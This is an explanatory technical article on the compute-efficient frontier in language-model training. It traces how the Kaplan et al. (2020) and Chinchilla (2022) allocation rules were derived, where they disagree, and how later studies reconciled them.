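# The compute-efficient frontier in language-model training

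## What the frontier is and how Kaplan et al. derived it in 2020

The compute-efficient frontier is the lowest loss that a language model can reach for each training compute budget, together with the model size and amount of data that reach it. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, and some split between model size and data gives the lowest loss.

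Before a language model reads text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss (L) measures how poorly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large sample of text and expressed in nats. A loss of 3 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is called the irreducible loss (E).

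Model size (N) is the number of parameters, and the amount of data (D) is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, roughly 6 × N × D. The factor is six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier survey of the compute used to train well-known systems, uses the same factor and the same unit, the PF-day. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

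Kaplan and colleagues found that these quantities are related by power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They found that the loss L falls as C^-0.05, where C is compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) discusses this at length.

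### Reading the frontier off a plot

Suppose a laboratory trains many models of different sizes and plots each one's loss against the compute used so far. A small model uses little compute per token, so its curve drops early, then flattens because the model has little capacity left. A large model uses more compute per token, so its curve drops later but ends lower. The frontier is the lower envelope of these curves, meaning the lowest loss that any of the models reaches at each amount of compute.

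Each curve touches the envelope at the budget for which its model size is the best choice. Below that budget a smaller model would reach a lower loss, and above it a larger one would. The curve is tangent to the envelope there because the envelope is by definition the lowest loss at each budget, so no curve can cross below it. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal proof. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a study of models trained on images as well as text, still uses the envelope to check another estimate, and keeps the model size and token count for each point on it.

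The term covers both the curve L(C), which gives the lowest loss for each compute budget C, and the line N(C), which gives the model size that achieves it. The amount of training data is then D = C/(6N). The optimal N grows as C^a, where a is the allocation exponent, which Kaplan and colleagues estimated at 0.73. A study can get L(C) nearly right and N(C) badly wrong, because models somewhat off the optimal size have only slightly higher loss.

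### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, on WebText2, a dataset of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link had to have earned at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that readers found it useful. The dataset contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some runs used subsets of the data as small as 22 million tokens.

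These counts cover only non-embedding parameters, so they leave out the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. When the tables were included, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size, but when they were excluded, models of different depths fell on a single line. Shape otherwise had little effect on loss. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This finding is important because it allows one number, N, to represent the whole model.

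Most runs trained the model for 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A run of this length processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes over WebText2. The learning rate in these runs, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve.

Later studies faulted parts of this set-up, and Kaplan et al. had doubts of their own. They tried various learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. But in their caveats they noted that a short run might do better with a higher learning rate, and that they had not tried this for runs that stop early, which are the runs that make up the frontier.

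Kaplan et al. derived two laws from these runs, each for cases where a single factor limits performance. When data and training time are plentiful, loss falls with model size N as N^-0.076. When the model is large and data is limited, loss falls with dataset size D as D^-0.095. For the data law, they trained one model design on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run once the loss on unseen text stopped falling.

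### Adjusting compute for batch size

The envelope of the raw curves gave an exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute. Kaplan et al. did not trust it for extrapolation because nearly every run had used the same batch size, 524,288 tokens, and no single batch size is efficient throughout training.

The reasoning goes back to McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. At each step the training program estimates which way to move the parameters by averaging over the examples in the batch. An estimate from a very small batch is mostly noise, so a batch twice as large does nearly the work of two steps, at no extra cost in total compute. An estimate from a very large batch is already close to the truth. Doubling that batch doubles the cost of the step and gains almost nothing. McCandlish and colleagues found that the number of steps S and the amount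 of data D needed to reach a given loss obey

(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and D_min are the fewest steps and the least data that could reach that loss. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min/S_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data, which is a reasonable compromise between speed and thrift.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and hardly at all on model size. It is about 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, so it doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. At a loss of 5 nats that comes to roughly 94,000 tokens, and at 3 nats to about 1.1 million. The fixed batch of 524,288 was far too large early in training and on the small side later. Since the right size keeps moving, the authors left the batch alone and corrected the accounts afterwards:

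C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the batch size used, and C_min is the compute the run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size. The correction divides the compute by about 6.6 for a run that stops at a loss of 5 nats and by about 1.5 for one that stops at 3. It shifts the low-compute, high-loss end of the curve furthest to the left, which flattens the curve and lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

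*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) argues that the "gradient noise scale", a common shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, rests on strong assumptions. This objection does not apply to the figures behind Kaplan and colleagues' correction, because they measured the critical batch size directly by varying the batch size. However, they measured it on only two model sizes, and they wrote that they were not especially confident in the formula far outside the range of losses they had explored.

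### The derivation

With compute adjusted, the authors could read the frontier off the data: L falls as C_min^-0.050 and the best N grows as C_min^0.73. In Appendix B of the paper they also derived it, from a formula that they had fitted to the learning curves:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, corrected for batch size, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants (6.5 × 10^13 parameters and 2,100 steps). The size term, which contains N, is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training and data. The training term, which contains S, is the additional loss that remains when training stops. The formula has no term for irreducible loss because Kaplan et al. saw no sign of the curves levelling off.

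Compute ties the two terms together. Each step processes B tokens, so C = 6NBS, and a budget C buys S = C/(6NB) steps. Substituting this gives

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (6NB × S_c/C)^0.76

At a fixed budget a larger N now pulls in both directions. The size term shrinks because the model has more capacity, while the training term grows because each step costs more and the budget buys fewer of them. The best N is where a small change in size makes no difference to the loss, that is, where the derivative of L with respect to N is zero. (B depends on L, but at that point L is not changing, so B drops out of the calculation.) The condition comes to

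0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term

The training term is then 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the size term, whatever the budget. So compute-efficient training stops when the loss is about 10% above the level the model would reach at convergence. By the fitted formula, a model with a billion parameters would converge to about 2.35 nats, and its training should stop near 2.58. This runs against the habit of training a model until it stops improving. A blog post of the time, *the scaling inconsistency*, gives the plainest account of why the 10% rule holds. Further steps would still help, but using the same compute to train a bigger model helps more.

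Because the ratio between the two terms of the loss is fixed along the frontier, each term is a constant share of L. Lowering the loss therefore requires N to grow as L^(-1/0.077), or L^-13.0, and S to grow as L^(-1/0.76), or L^-1.3. The critical batch size grows as L^-4.8. Compute is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it grows as L^-19.1, and loss falls as C^-0.052. The allocation exponent is 13.0/19.1, which is model size's share of the compute exponent.

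That share is 0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71, because in the main text they use 0.054 for the compute exponent where the appendix has 0.052. Both sets of predictions are close to the measured values, which are 0.050 for the compute exponent and 0.73 for the share, and they called the agreement excellent. The agreement shows that the formula summarises the runs well. But they had fitted the formula to those same runs, so a fault common to all the runs would affect both the measured and the predicted exponents. They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws.

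### The allocation rule

By the measured exponents, when compute increases tenfold, the best model has 10^0.73 = 5.4 times the parameters and trains on 10^0.27 = 1.9 times the data, and its loss is 11% lower. Most of the additional data goes into making batches 1.7 times larger, while the number of steps rises by only 7%. A developer with enough machines could therefore use the extra compute without running many more steps in sequence.

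The paper's summary table sets the absolute scale at 1.3 billion parameters and 2 × 10^10 tokens for 1 PF-day of compute. An equation in the main text lists 4 × 10^10 tokens, but working it through gives 2.2 × 10^10, close to the table's figure. For larger compute budgets, the rule prescribes the following.

| Budget C_min (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss (nats per token) |
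|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 | 1.88 |

A full run of the largest model in the study used about 14 PF-days of compute before the batch correction, so the lower two rows of the table are extrapolation. The rule also looks strangest in those rows, where the largest model sees less than one token per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues concluded, "Big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI acted on this conclusion with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

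Kaplan et al. also estimated what a developer would save by following the rule. They compared a run that stops when its loss is 10% above the converged value with one that continues until it is within 2%, which they took as typical practice. To reach the same loss, the efficient run uses a model 2.7 times larger, makes 7.7 times fewer parameter updates and needs 65% less compute.

A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Departing from the optimum can be worthwhile, because a smaller model takes less compute to run once it is in use, and one 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45% fewer training steps. But because loss changes so little near the optimum, the best size is hard to locate, and small errors in the measured loss can shift the estimate a long way.

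### The contradiction near 10^4 PF-days

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold at every scale. Along the frontier, data grow only as C^0.27. Under the data law, the lowest achievable loss falls as D^-0.095, however large the model and however long it trains. The data therefore set a lower bound on loss that falls only as about C^-0.03. Loss along the frontier falls faster, as C^-0.05, so it must eventually reach that bound. Beyond that point, the loss predicted for a compute-efficient model is lower than the data law allows for any model.

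The authors placed the crossing at around 10^4 PF-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The warning is fair, because the lines cross at about 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days with the summary table's figure for data, but at about 10^5 with the main text's 4 × 10^10 tokens.

The cautious interpretation is that at least one law fails at or before the crossing. Kaplan et al. also conjectured that the crossing marks the point where Transformers have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language data, and that 1.7 nats is a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of text. This conjecture requires much stronger evidence, because it assumes that the fitted lines remain meaningful several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, in the region where at least one of them must fail.

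Later that year, much of the same group returned to the problem in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They found the same collision in models of small images and suggested a less dramatic resolution. Larger models learn more from each token the first time they see it, and the learning curves of the largest ones were already approaching the loss floor set by the amount of data. Once a model learns nearly everything it can in a single pass, the 10% rule no longer applies, because the model finishes that pass within 10% of its converged loss. The frontier would then bend to follow the floor, and further progress would depend on more data. Henighan and colleagues said they were not certain this was right. They also could not get a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss of text from even the largest language models, which leaves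 the 1.7-nat figure with little support.

Training budgets have since gone far past the point where the 2020 laws cross. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million PF-days, which is several hundred times the budget at the crossing. The location of the crossing depends on how much data goes with each budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that allocation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

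## How Chinchilla changed the allocation rule in 2022

In the two years after GPT-3, developers tripled the size of the largest dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token, but did not train them on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists five of the largest dense models of the time.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
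|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

A shortage of text does not explain these token counts, at least for Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which Gopher's training used 12.8%. The MT-NLG team had less to spare. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports a dataset of 339 billion tokens and a run that ended after 270 billion.

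### How closely GPT-3 followed the 2020 rule

All ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper also worked on GPT-3. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) credit the scaling paper for their general approach and write that, based on its analysis, "we train much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical." Their version with about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million.

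GPT-3's developers did not take its exact size from the earlier allocation rule. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so the smallest saw 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest 1.7. They said they chose this range of sizes to test whether loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a fixed token count suits that test better than a compute-efficient split would.

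With GPT-3, OpenAI moved in the direction Kaplan et al. recommended in 2020, but their rule would have produced a much larger model. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,650 PF-days. Kaplan et al. stated their rule in terms of C_min, and a run at the critical batch size uses twice C_min. Brown and colleagues used a measured estimate of the critical size to help choose their batch sizes, so halving GPT-3's compute is a fair conversion. The rule then gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens.

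In the GPT-3 results, loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This also appeared to confirm the 2020 frontier, but it showed the loss at each budget and provided little evidence about the best model size.

### Three ways to estimate the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the allocation exponent a in three ways.

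One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used the envelope of training curves, as the 2020 work had. The researchers trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, so that for any token count some run had a schedule of about the right length. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. Every run they picked was in the last 15% of its schedule, a sign that a model does best when the schedule ends with the training. They attributed the 2020 result partly to schedules that did not end when training did. The envelope gave a = 0.50, where the optimal model size grows as compute to the power a.

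The IsoFLOP method uses only finished runs. The researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a valley, because the smallest models can't use the data well and the largest are trained on too little of it. Fitting a parabola to each valley locates its minimum, and a power law fitted to the nine minima gave a = 0.49. This is the most direct of the three estimates because it compares finished runs that used equal compute and requires no formula for the loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses a close variant.

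Finally, the authors fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the added loss from training on only D tokens. (B is a fitted constant here, not a batch size.) The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan et al. had no E in their formula and counted training steps instead of tokens.

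The exponent a follows from the formula in a few lines. At a budget C the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As in the 2020 derivation, the best N is where the derivative of L is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Putting C/(6N) back in for D and collecting the powers of N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If the two terms shrank at the same rate (α = β), both exponents would be one half. In the fit, the data term shrinks a little more slowly, so data has to grow a little faster than model size. The printed values of α and β give an exponent for N of a = 0.28/0.62 = 0.45. The paper reports 0.46, and the difference comes from rounding in the printed values.

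E = 1.69 is close to the 1.7 nats that Kaplan et al. guessed for the irreducible loss of text, but the match is probably a coincidence. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, and both choices affect the loss per token.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

When the exponent a is near 0.5, a tenfold increase in compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times as much data. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays the same at every scale, at about 20 in the envelope estimates. A model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. For a model of GPT-3's size, the paper's table gives 3.7 trillion tokens and its text gives 4.2 trillion, both at least twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on.

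The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures, and it is less general than its popularity suggests. The fitted formula has a slightly lower exponent a, so its ratio of tokens to parameters rises with scale. The paper's projections from this formula are 27 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters, 61 at 67 billion and 94 at a trillion. The 0.04 difference in the exponent has little effect within the range of the experiments, but it changes the amount of data for a trillion-parameter model by a factor of more than four.

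### Both rules at Gopher's budget

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,670 PF-days. By the 2020 rule, with C_min again taken as half of that, the best model has

1.3 billion × 3,333^0.73 = 485 billion parameters

and the budget pays for about 200 billion tokens. By the envelope method, the best model has 67 billion parameters and trains on about 1.5 trillion tokens. The two recommendations differ by a factor of seven in both size and data.

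The fitted formula puts a price on the difference. The table applies the published constants to four ways of spending roughly this budget.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan et al.'s rule | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.043 | 0.282 | 2.02 |
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
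| Lowest loss under the formula | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

In the top row, nearly all the avoidable loss comes from the data term, so adding parameters can reduce the loss only slightly. The optimum is flat, as the bottom two rows show: halving the model and doubling the data changes the predicted loss by less than 0.01. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* projected an optimum of 40 billion parameters from the formula (the printed constants are rounded) and 67 billion from the envelope method, and put the best size somewhere between 40 and 70 billion.

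The budgets in the table are not exactly equal. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, lists 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher, while 6 × N × D gives only 5.04 × 10^23. If Gopher had used the full 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, as calculated by 6 × N × D, it would have been trained on 343 billion tokens and its predicted loss would be 1.98, so the ranking would not change.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that even the gap of 0.06 nats between Gopher and the formula's best split takes a lot of compute to close. Under the formula, a run with the best split could match Gopher's loss with between a fifth and a quarter of the compute, and the loss of Kaplan et al.'s split with about a seventh. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the change of rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its reference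 budget for 2023, and by more at larger budgets. It also cautions that it is unclear which recipe many developers followed. GPT-3 and Gopher both lay between the two rules, so the improvement in practice was probably smaller than a comparison of the rules suggests.

### Testing the new rule

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first tested the two rules against each other at 10^21 FLOP, where the 2020 rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. Of two models trained with the same batch size, learning rate and model proportions, the one with 2.80 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion.

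The comparison was clean, but a single pair of runs could not establish which recommended size was better. At that budget the two sizes differ by a factor of only 1.6, and the fitted formula predicts a loss gap of about 0.02 nats between the trained models. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that changing only the random seed moves the loss by about that much.

DeepMind's larger test was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took about the same compute to train. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also beat MT-NLG on most of the tests they shared, although MT-NLG has more than seven times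 as many parameters and took about 50% more compute to train. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also takes less compute to run than Gopher or MT-NLG.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the new split, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a modified tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a trial using models with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's optimiser and stored copy clearly beat Gopher's. DeepMind's researchers also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material, so they put less weight on raw prediction scores than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

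Those prediction scores allow a rough check on the formula. On the web pages in the Pile, a public collection of text, Chinchilla's loss per byte was 3.5% lower than Gopher's. The formula predicts a loss 2.8% lower on the models' own training data. The test text differs from the training data, and the optimiser probably contributed to Chinchilla's lower loss, but the prediction was about the right size for models far larger than any used to fit the formula.

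### Limits of the 2022 estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged having little evidence at large scale. Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable large runs, with nothing in between, and their largest IsoFLOP budget was about 1/190 of Gopher's. Chinchilla's success shows that Gopher was too big for its budget, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best choice. The paper's own formula implies that a model half that size would have done as well.

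All the runs behind the estimates also made less than one pass over their data, so the rule applies to a developer who always has fresh text. The paper left training with repeated text to future work. This limitation matters more under the new rule than the old one because the new rule requires much more data. Chinchilla's training made 1.24 passes over the web portion of its dataset and 3.4 over Wikipedia. The kind of text seemed to matter less, since IsoFLOP runs on C4, a dataset of web pages, gave a = 0.50 and runs on computer code gave a = 0.53.

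Hoffmann et al. also found that the frontier is not quite a power law. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the frontier points, the slopes differed, and the best model size grew more slowly at high compute. A single straight line would overestimate the best size for large budgets. They did not correct for this curvature, but suggested that it also explains why the formula predicts a smaller best size than the other two methods do, since their fitting procedure gave more weight to the larger runs.

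The new allocation nearly removes a contradiction that Kaplan et al. had found in their own laws. Under their 2020 allocation, the lower bound that data sets on loss falls only as C^-0.03, more slowly than the frontier's C^-0.050, so the two lines cross near 10^4 PF-days. When data grows as C^0.5, the 2020 data law gives the bound an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.048. The lines are then so close to parallel that they would not meet within any realistic budget. This calculation combines laws from two different sets of experiments, so it is only indicative, but it suggests that the crossing came from the 2020 allocation and not from a property of language.

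## Why the two estimates differed, and how the frontier is estimated in 2026

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the 2020 learning-rate schedule, which was 131 billion tokens long for every run. Kaplan et al. took the losses for shorter runs from partway through these long runs, before the learning rate had come down, so the losses were too high. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look less effective than it is, which contributed to the larger allocation exponent. They also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

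"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) showed that a learning-rate schedule that doesn't match the length of the training run raises the loss, but it did not show that the mismatch changes the best model size. Two studies from 2024 found that the mismatch has little effect on the best size, and that the small size of the 2020 models contributed much more to the difference between the two estimates.

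### Correcting the 2020 set-up one factor at a time

For *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues recreated the 2020 experiment and then corrected its suspected faults one after another. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, and on OpenWebText2, which resembles the 2020 dataset. For each of 12 compute budgets, up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, they used an IsoFLOP curve to find the best model size.

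They set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan et al. measured before adjusting for batch size. The more familiar 0.73 is the adjusted figure.

| Set-up | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
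| Decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the decay. The two datasets give nearly the same exponent at every step, so a difference in text probably did not cause the disagreement.

The last layer of a language model turns its internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in these models. Kaplan et al. left this layer out of both model size and compute. Leaving it out removes 94% of the parameters from the smallest model in the new study but only 8% from the largest. On a logarithmic plot of best model size against compute, the points for small models therefore shift down and to the left while those for large models barely move, which makes the line through them steeper.

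In the 2020 runs, the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model size. At the smallest budget Porian and colleagues used, 1.25 × 10^16 FLOP, a split of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of 10 million parameters about 200 million tokens, an eighth of the warmup. Training would end with the learning rate still well below its peak. The model with the lowest loss at that budget is therefore a smaller one, which trains on more tokens and gets further through the warmup. At the largest budget, the same split gives 9 billion tokens, and the warmup matters little. A long warmup thus makes the best model look too small at low budgets but not at high ones, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Porian and colleagues corrected this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

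Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length as a remedy, but this lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. None of the best runs at these budgets used more than 10 billion tokens, and after 10 billion tokens a 131-billion-token schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so the runs on the 2020 frontier had an effectively constant learning rate. Matched decay reduced their loss, especially at larger budgets, but barely changed the best model size.

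The remaining fault was in the optimizer settings. At the 2020 batch size of 524,288 tokens, a 200-million-token run has only about 390 steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging constants separately for each model size. Their batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. They then found an exponent of 0.50, and extending their fitted line to Chinchilla's compute budget gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size.

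This also explains how Kaplan et al. got from 0.88 to 0.73 in 2020. Their batch-size adjustment corrected for the oversized batches but not for the missing layer or the long warmup. When Porian and colleagues kept their own tuned settings but reintroduced those two faults, they got 0.72.

They tuned the settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio. They judged the effect small, partly because the original settings had already favoured longer runs at small scale. The tuned settings also gave an exponent of 0.52 on a dataset not used for tuning.

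The faults had much less effect on the 2020 curve of loss against compute, because two errors nearly cancelled each other out. Long warmup and oversized batches raised the losses of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count understated how much compute those models used.

### Deriving the 2020 exponent from Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion, mostly by algebra, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They started from the formula fitted to the Chinchilla runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and asked what exponent Kaplan et al. would have measured if the formula were true.

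The formula uses total parameters, so they needed to relate these to the non-embedding count. If models keep the same proportions, the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, and the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. From the Chinchilla models they estimated

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. A model with a billion non-embedding parameters has 1.05 billion in total, but one with a million has 5.7 million.

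The effect on the exponent is easiest to see in a model so small that the embedding table holds nearly all its parameters. Suppose total parameters and tokens should grow equally, so that both double when compute quadruples. Doubling the total parameters then means doubling the width, which multiplies the non-embedding parameters by eight. Non-embedding compute is proportional to non-embedding parameters times tokens, so it rises 16-fold. The exponent relating non-embedding parameters to non-embedding compute is therefore 0.75, because 16^0.75 = 8. In large models the table's share of the parameters is negligible, and the exponent returns to 0.5.

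Pearce and Song then simulated training curves for 20 models across the 2020 size range and fitted a single power law to the frontier of those curves. The exponent was 0.74 with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues reported, and 0.78 with the corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). As a check, they trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

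They also reconciled the loss exponents. In Kaplan et al.'s unadjusted fit, the whole loss falls as C^-0.057, with no floor. In the Chinchilla formula, only the part above the irreducible loss E follows a power law, with exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.178 with the corrected constants and 0.155 with the original ones. If the loss is 3.00 nats and E is 1.82, ten times the compute cuts the 1.18 nats above the floor to 0.78. The total loss then falls to 2.60, or roughly as C^-0.06 over that step. Fitting a law without a floor to the simulated curves gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, near Kaplan et al.'s 0.057. Such a law can fit small models well but predict too low a loss for large ones, because it assumes that the loss falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute.

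Both studies conclude that Kaplan et al.'s parameter counting was the largest single cause of the difference, and that Chinchilla's exponent does not depend on careful learning-rate decay. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, using several decay schedules per model instead of one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

The two papers differ on whether the way parameters are counted is enough to explain the gap. Pearce and Song reproduce 0.73 without any warmup, while Porian and colleagues needed both the missing layer and the long warmup to get there. Part of the difference comes from model size, because Pearce and Song's simulation includes models with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, where the counting effect is very strong. The contributions in the table above also depend on the order in which the corrections are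 applied. The direction of each error is well established, but it is still unclear exactly how much of the gap each one explains.

Work from 2026 supports the counting explanation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied networks whose units send binary signals. From one set of runs, they got an exponent of 0.75 when they counted no vocabulary tables, 0.62 when they counted the output table, and 0.56 when they counted both. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report that including or excluding embeddings reproduces the gap even in two-layer Transformers.

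### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI traced the disagreement between the Chinchilla formula and the study's other two methods to errors in the fit. They recovered 245 of the runs from a published figure by reading each point's position and colour, excluded five outliers, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
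| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

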